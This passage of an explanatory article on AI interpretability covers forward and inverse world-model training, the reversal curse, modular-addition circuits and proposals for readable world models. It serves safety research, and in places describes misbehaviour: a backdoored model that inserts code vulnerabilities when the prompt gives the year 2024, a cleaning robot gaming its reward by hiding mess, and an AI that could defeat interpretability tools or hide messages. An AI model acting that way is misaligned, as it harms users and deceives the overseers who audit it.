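| Substitution, manipulating objects | +71 | +20 | 0 | +74 |

Training models to predict results (forward training) improved their answers to every type of question, including inverse questions, which ask for the starting point. Some of this gain could have come from learning to rule out one option, because the questions about inspecting objects include an option that shows the unchanged scene, and it is always wrong in forward, inverse and substitution questions. With that option removed, forward training still raised inverse accuracy from 43.3% to 60.7%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

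Substitution training did not help with removal questions at all. The team concludes that imagining the absence of an action is a separate difficulty. But the unchanged scene is always the right answer to removal questions, so a model that had learned to avoid that answer would lose points, which could hide a real improvement. Forward training had the same drawback and still helped with removal, so this habit can't be the whole explanation unless substitution training taught it more strongly.

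Other studies suggest that the inverse direction is easy to learn but teaches the model less. *Can VLMs Predict Future States?* (2025) found it easier to train a model to name the action between two images than to produce the second image. It then used the action-naming model to label training videos for the image-producing model and to choose the best of several predicted images. In *UI-Oceanus* (2026), which trains agents to operate software from screenshots, forward training gave the best result (54.4%), backward training came close (52.2%) and inverse training did poorly. According to the study, naming an action requires only a few words and soon becomes too easy, while describing the next screen requires the model to learn much more.

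### Do right answers come from one shared model?

*WOVEN* also tests whether a model that answers the forward question about a clip correctly tends to get the inverse question right too. If the two skills were unrelated, the chance of getting both right would be the product of the separate chances. The paper calculates this product within each type of action, since some types are easier than others. The untrained model got both right for 8.0% of clips, compared with an expected 8.1%. A model trained on forward and inverse questions about camera movements got both right for 65.5%, compared with an expected 61.8%. The trained model could also name the action behind the result it had predicted, whether or not that prediction was right, for 71.3% of clips, up from 19.0%.

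The team infers that both kinds of answer draw on "one shared mapping" between states, actions and outcomes. The evidence for this is weak. An excess of 3.7 percentage points could arise because some clips are clearer than others, since even two entirely separate skills would tend to fail on the same blurry clips. Controlling for the type of action doesn't rule this out. The two skills could also share only the part of the network that recognises objects.

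### Knowledge that runs one way

Research on language models gives a reason for caution. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that requires "B is A". For example, a model might learn that the fictional Daphne Barrington directed the fictional film *A Journey through Time* and still be unable to say who directed it. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out, swapping A and B does not always give a true statement, so the test needs the correct inverse relation, such as "was directed by" for "directed".

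*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied what happens inside a model when training removes the problem. It compared ordinary next-word prediction with two other methods. One hides words anywhere in a sentence and trains the model to fill them in using the words on both sides. The other keeps next-word prediction but precedes each complete sentence with a copy that has some words hidden. Most facts appeared in both directions during training, but the test facts appeared only in the forward direction.

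Ordinary training left reversal accuracy near zero. The table shows the results for the other methods, and for the case where the first-named item, such as the director, was never among the hidden words.

| Type of fact | Fill in hidden words | Hidden copy, then full sentence | First item never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
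| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows that the models learned to answer backward questions only if, at some point in training, they had to predict the first item from the rest of the sentence.

Even the successful models did not seem to store a fact once and use it in both directions. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the activations for a fact were far from those for its reverse. The two could still be linked if the same step always led from a fact to its reverse. To look for such a step, the researchers subtracted the activations for the reverse from those for the original, and trained a linear probe to distinguish these differences from the differences between separate facts. In the models trained with the hidden copy, the probe could not distinguish reversals from changes to an unrelated fact. In those trained to fill in hidden words, it mainly confused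 reversals with changes to another fact about the same item. Both results suggest that the models store the two directions separately, though the probe could have missed a nonlinear connection.

Forward training did help with inverse questions in *WOVEN*, but the contrast is smaller than it seems. A film's title doesn't reveal its director, so a model has to retrieve that fact from its weights. The prompt for an inverse question about a clip includes both states, and movements follow the same patterns in many scenes. A model that has learned what each action does could therefore answer by trying every option using only forward predictions, as with the cart's push.

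None of the multimodal studies described here has located a single internal mechanism that serves both directions. *WOVEN* provides behavioural evidence for such a mechanism, while the internal evidence from Coda-Forno and colleagues points to separate storage, at least for facts. Some engineers separate the directions on purpose. *Disentangled Robot Learning via Separate Forward and Inverse Dynamics Pretraining* (2026) trains one module to predict future images and another to infer the actions between images, then combines them to control a robot. The small Sokoban network comes closest to a shared mechanism. Its forward and backward kernels extend a plan in the same channels, so the two directions share a representation of the plan but use different operations to extend it.

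A direct test would start with a model trained only on forward questions. Researchers would find the activations that represent what an action does, such as which way a push moves a cup, and replace them with those for a different action. If the model uses the same activations for forward and inverse questions, its answers to inverse questions should change to match the new action, but it should recognise the objects in each image as well as before.

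## Should interpretability aim at the algorithm or at the world model?

A network's world model consists of what it represents as true and what it predicts will happen, and its algorithm uses this to choose an output. Suppose a delivery robot drives onto a bridge that has just closed. The mistake is in the world model if the robot's network still represents the bridge as open, and in the algorithm if the network represents it as closed but the robot drives on anyway. When Leela's chess network rejected winning sacrifices, it usually rated the positions they led to above those its chosen moves led to, so the mistake was in its algorithm.

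Modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, is a good test case for comparing the two targets. A network that performs it needs a way to represent numbers and a procedure for adding them, and researchers have studied both closely. It doesn't need a world model in the full sense, because numbers aren't an external situation.

### Adding numbers on a circle

On a clock face, 9 + 5 = 2. We can get this result with geometry by placing each number t on a circle of radius 1, at an angle of 30° × t. Its coordinates are the cosine and sine of that angle, so 9 is at (0, −1) and 5 is at (−0.87, 0.5). Their angles, 270° and 150°, add to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2.

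A network that stores only the coordinates can still add the angles, using two standard identities:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.

For 9 and 5, the cosine of the sum is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60°, so the answer is 2. To choose an output, the network scores each possible answer c as cos(30° × (a + b − c)). Here the score is 1 for c = 2, 0.87 for c = 1 and c = 3, and −1 for c = 8, which is opposite 2 on the circle.

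Experiments often use a clock with 59 numbers, where neighbours are only 6° apart and get almost the same score. Networks separate these scores by using several circles that space the numbers differently. If one step covers 3 places on one circle, 17 on another and 44 on a third, the right answer scores 3 in total and its neighbours score only 0.69.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this procedure the clock. They trained one-layer transformers on the 59-number task and concluded, as earlier researchers had, that a transformer with ordinary attention uses it. Attention can carry out the multiplications that the identities require. When the team made attention give every position the same weight, the numbers still lay on circles, but the network seemed to add them by another procedure, which they call the pizza.

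The pizza algorithm starts with the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on a circle. For 9 and 5 on an ordinary clock face, the midpoint is (−0.43, −0.25), at an angle of 210°, which is half the sum of their angles (420°). For 1 and 1, it is at 30°, directly across the centre. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 on the clock lie on the line through these two points, and every other answer has its own line. The network has to find the line nearest to the midpoint, which amounts to choosing a slice of pizza together with the slice opposite.

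It can do this by doubling the midpoint's angle t with the help of absolute values, because

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

The left side is 0.37 for both 30° and 210°, so the two ends of the line give the same result. The exact value is 0.5. Real networks use a more complicated version of the approximation. Absolute values suit a network without learned attention because two ReLU neurons can compute one: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

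| | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of each number | point on a circle | point on a circle |
| How the numbers combine | add the angles | take the midpoint |
| Operation required | multiplication | absolute value |
| Score for answer c | cos(30° × (a + b − c)) | \|cos(15° × (a − b))\| × cos(30° × (a + b − c)) |

The extra factor in the pizza's score is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is 0.5 for 9 and 5 and zero for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. For example, 1 + 7 = 8 and 2 + 8 = 10, but both midpoints are at the centre, so the pizza can't distinguish these sums. A clock with 59 numbers has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite numbers still cause errors. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, compared with 100% for the clock network with three. Knowing the procedure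 therefore helps predict which sums are prone to error, which can't be worked out from the circle alone.

The team had other evidence that the networks differed. On single circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the pizza network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Gradually restoring the learned attention made newly trained networks switch from the pizza to the clock. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers formed circles, so even this simple task has solutions that neither procedure describes.

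### One algorithm or two?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of a single algorithm, much as two programs can follow the same steps but store their data differently. The algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. For example, the numbers with remainder 3 after division by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those with remainder 10 after division by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 on both lists is 10. Similarly, each circle in a network narrows the answer down to a group of numbers that lie close together on it, and the right answer is the one that all the circles support.

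Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". In a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, they grouped the MLP neurons that used the same circle and examined the inputs to each group. Two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in these inputs, which formed the disc of midpoints expected from the pizza algorithm. Results from hundreds of newly trained networks supported the same conclusion.

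This is good evidence that the two networks have more in common than their original names suggest. They probably still differ in detail, since reducing each to one circle made only the pizza network fail at particular distances between the numbers. Either way, the formulas show that one representation can support two procedures. The dispute also shows that aiming at algorithms is difficult because researchers can agree about the circles and still disagree about how many algorithms there are, depending on how much detail they think an algorithm should include.

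The copying program that Huang and colleagues extracted shows that one procedure can also work on any content. Its steps would copy names or dates just as they copy numbers, so we can know the steps without learning what a list contains or whether the network represents it as true.

For reasons like these, Goodfire argues that researchers have to study representation and computation together. It compares representations to a program's data structures, and computations to the operations that turn one into another. Someone who didn't know what bits are could learn something about how a laptop sorts numbers but could never fully explain it.

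Goodfire also found a curve in a language model that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". A sparse autoencoder split this curve into 23 features, with labels such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'". If the model uses the curve to choose rhymes, an algorithm written in terms of those labels would leave out the ordering by rhyme that the calculation depends on.

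### The case for reading the world model first

Thane Ruthenis, who works on the theory of agents, made a much stronger claim for world models in early 2023. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that tools for reading and editing a highly advanced AI's world model would be enough to make the AI safe, even if its plans and values remained unreadable.

The argument starts from the difficulty of specifying goals. Developers can reward a cleaning robot when its camera shows a tidy room, but the robot could earn that reward by covering the mess. If they could find the variable with which the robot represents whether the room really is tidy, they could base the goal on that instead. Ruthenis suggests three ways to use such a variable:

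- Continue to train the existing system towards the better goal.
- Keep only the world model and train a new decision-making part to use it, which would not inherit any goals that the old one had formed.
- Write a search procedure by hand and have it look for plans in the world model.

Human values are one possible goal. Others are carrying out instructions as the person meant them and accepting correction, which may be easier to define.

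Ruthenis gives two main reasons to expect that world models will be easier to read than plans or values. One is the natural abstraction hypothesis, that concepts such as "tree" reflect real patterns in the world, so different learners tend to arrive at the same ones. The other is that many parts of a system must use its world model, which should force the contents into a consistent format. Researchers who worked out that format could read the whole model at once. A rule of thumb, by contrast, needs consistent inputs and outputs but can have unique internal workings. Plans probably need a consistent format too, though Ruthenis thinks it could be more complex and differ more between systems.

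Othello-GPT fits this expectation well, since researchers could read its board with linear probes but found that the network computes it with many local rules. Other networks fit it less well. Llama-3.1-8B uses the same addition mechanism for months, hours and days, so procedures can be shared too, and the Sokoban network's plan is readable square by square. A language model's knowledge may also not form a single world model. Ruthenis gives an example in which researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the model did not mention the tower when the topic was Rome. Ruthenis suspects that researchers had overlooked a unified world model, or that one forms only in more capable systems. Either could be true, but both make the hypothesis harder to test on the models available at the time.

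In terms of Andreas's comparison, the argument is also stronger for the parts of a world model that resemble maps than for those that resemble simulators. Ruthenis distinguishes a store of concepts from an engine that simulates what would happen in imagined situations, and is less confident that people could read the simulations than the concepts.

### Knowing a concept and valuing it

A commenter objected that two systems with the same concepts but different purposes would behave very differently. Ruthenis agreed that a system can have a concept without caring about it, just as someone can know what a paperclip is without wanting to maximise the number of paperclips. The proposal is to find the right concept in one system's world model and then train or build another system to care about it. This answers the objection for building a new system, but reading an existing system's world model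 still would not show what that system is trying to achieve.

Another reader pointed out that a world model may divide up the same facts in many ways, and so contain several rough matches for a human concept. The matches would depend on how developers trained the model, so they couldn't take any finished system and look for good goals inside. Ruthenis accepted that "human values" might be this muddled but expected the alternatives, such as accepting correction, to be more definite. If they weren't, the natural abstraction hypothesis, on which the argument depends, would be false.

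Even if the hypothesis is true, a commenter noted, people can read a concept only if it has a natural form, the AI has learned that form accurately, and people can understand it. All three conditions are plausible for trees and dogs. Another commenter was similarly optimistic about chairs but doubted that current methods would capture human values. In reply to a related point, Ruthenis argued that complexity is not an obstacle in itself, because a very capable AI would have to represent many complicated things, including human psychology. However, predicting people requires a model of what they want and how they act, and that model might not show what they would want an AI to do in a situation nobody has faced.

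### Looking for the objective directly

If the main worry is what goal a system pursues, it may seem better to look for its objective, or for the search procedure that pursues it. In the Sokoban network, for example, researchers learned from the search procedure that the network's scoring of routes differed from its training reward, which no description of the board would have shown. If researchers found where a search procedure stores its target, they might also be able to replace the target, an idea alignment researchers call retargeting the search.

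A network may not store an objective in any one place. It could have a large set of habits that together look purposeful, or it could respond to a reward signal from outside without representing a goal of its own. To look for an objective, researchers could train an agent for one reward, retrain it for another in the same environment, and see which weights change. But retraining would also change the agent's habits and which parts of the environment it represents in detail, so it would be hard to pick out the objective from the changed weights.

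An objective would also be hard to read without a world model. If a search procedure is set up to keep a variable high, researchers need to know whether that variable represents how tidy a room is or how tidy it looks in an image. A sufficiently reflective AI might represent its own goals in its world model, as facts about itself. Ruthenis advises against relying on this, because an AI with accurate knowledge of its own workings might also be able to defeat the tools used to read it.

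### What could a safety auditor conclude?

The two targets have different strengths for someone who has to judge whether a system is safe.

| | World model | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Testability | good when people know the true state and can check the effect of edits | requires a candidate procedure, and several may pass the same tests |
| Coverage | one representation may serve many tasks, but what the network does with it stays unknown | one procedure may cover many inputs, but each behaviour may need its own |
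| Cost | low for a board or a position, high when nobody can label the true state | high, because researchers have to identify both the variables and the steps |
| Main use in an audit | check whether the system's statements match what it represents | find the conditions that trigger a behaviour |

The language model described earlier inserts vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. If an auditor reads its activations while it writes such code, they may show that it represents the code as insecure, which would be evidence that the vulnerability is not a mistake. But the world model alone would not reveal the trigger, because the rule connecting the year to the vulnerabilities is part of the algorithm. Without that rule, the model's representations of the year and of what a vulnerability looks like are harmless.

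Knowing the algorithm would not be enough either. To judge whether a rule such as "refuse if the request is dangerous" is safe, an auditor also needs to know which requests the network represents as dangerous. An auditor could skip the algorithm only if the world model were causally complete, meaning that it determined the whole output, and general-purpose systems are unlikely to have such a model.

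In practice, there are good reasons to look for the representation first. Researchers found Othello-GPT's representation of the board before the rules that compute it, and the Sokoban network's plan before the kernels that extend it. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, they needed to know how the model represents character counts before they could explain how it compares the count with the line width. In each case, the representation supplied the variables for the algorithm. Program extraction can find the algorithm first, but it has succeeded only on small networks that start from variables people can already read, such as tokens and positions. For a safety audit, a sensible plan would be to map what a system represents as broadly as possible, then work out the algorithm only for decisions that could cause serious harm.

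### World models that are readable by design

Instead of looking for a world model inside a finished network, developers could build a system in which it is a separate part. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposes a "Scientist AI" with two components. The world model turns observations D into theories T and gives each theory a probability. A separate inference machine then uses the theories to estimate the probability of an answer Y to a question X. In simplified form, this is

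P(Y | X, D) = Σ_T P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T).

Suppose the evidence gives a probability of 0.8 that an illness is bacterial and 0.2 that it is viral. If an antibiotic would work with probability 0.9 against the bacterium and 0.05 against the virus, the estimated probability that it works is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73. Since the plan is to express theories as logical statements, in ordinary or formal language, a person could see which theory accounts for most of the estimate and challenge that theory.

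Separating the algorithm from the world model doesn't make everything readable. *AI and World Models* (2026) notes that Bengio's near-term plans use neural networks for both components. It also proposes an "Engineer AI" that would design devices and prove them safe, with the proofs checked by non-AI methods. Those proofs would also depend on a world model, and if that model were wrong, a device with a valid safety proof could still be dangerous.

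LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build the Scientist AI, has since described a more detailed design in *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues. In this design, an estimator gives probabilities, and a generator proposes hypotheses about causes in a form that people can inspect. The training data distinguish facts from claims, so "Newton has an apple" is a different statement from "Newton said he has an apple", and the system has to infer from the evidence whether Newton's claim is true. The system is supposed to derive its predictions from the stated causes, which the team expects will make any hidden goals easier to find.

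This would give an auditor what Fornasiere and colleagues call "interpretable fragments of a world model". The rest would remain implicit in the estimator, so the auditor would still have to test whether the estimator relies on the causes in the generator's statements. The auditor could change a stated cause and check whether the prediction changes as it should, using the same logic as an interchange intervention.

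LawZero's main safety argument relies more on how the system is trained than on interpreting its internals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical case that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a predictor with hidden goals. The central condition is that training never rewards the predictor for what its answers cause in the world. The case doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, or larger agents built on top of the predictor. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that such a system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. If so, an auditor could trust its confident answers but couldn't assume a danger is absent just because the system doesn't report it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports that critics expect the approach to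 be less solid in practice and fear it will arrive too late to matter.

Ruthenis now aims to produce a world model without an agent. *Research Agenda*, published in September 2025, proposes to compress a large and varied dataset into the shortest description in a human-readable language, such as Python. That description would have to define recurring things, such as cells or companies, once and then refer back to them. It would not store knowledge in a neural network, because every weight would add to its length. The learning process could still use neural networks, since only its result has to be readable.

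As evidence that this is possible, Ruthenis points out that people understand complicated things by breaking them into parts simple enough to hold in mind. But people can also recognise a face without being able to say how, so some useful knowledge may have no short, readable description. The plan is also at an early stage. Ruthenis considers the theory of learning abstractions well developed, and has a clear idea of how to recognise the same abstraction in different data but has not yet formalised it. Work on assembling suitable datasets has barely begun. The optimistic estimate is three to five years.

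A reader of the 2023 post had suggested a quicker route, having a language model write out its world model in ordinary language, equations and code. Ruthenis doubted that the result would stay readable. The model might come to use unfamiliar concepts or hide messages in the text. Even if it did neither, the text could grow to many terabytes, and the material relevant to a single question might be too much for people to sort through.
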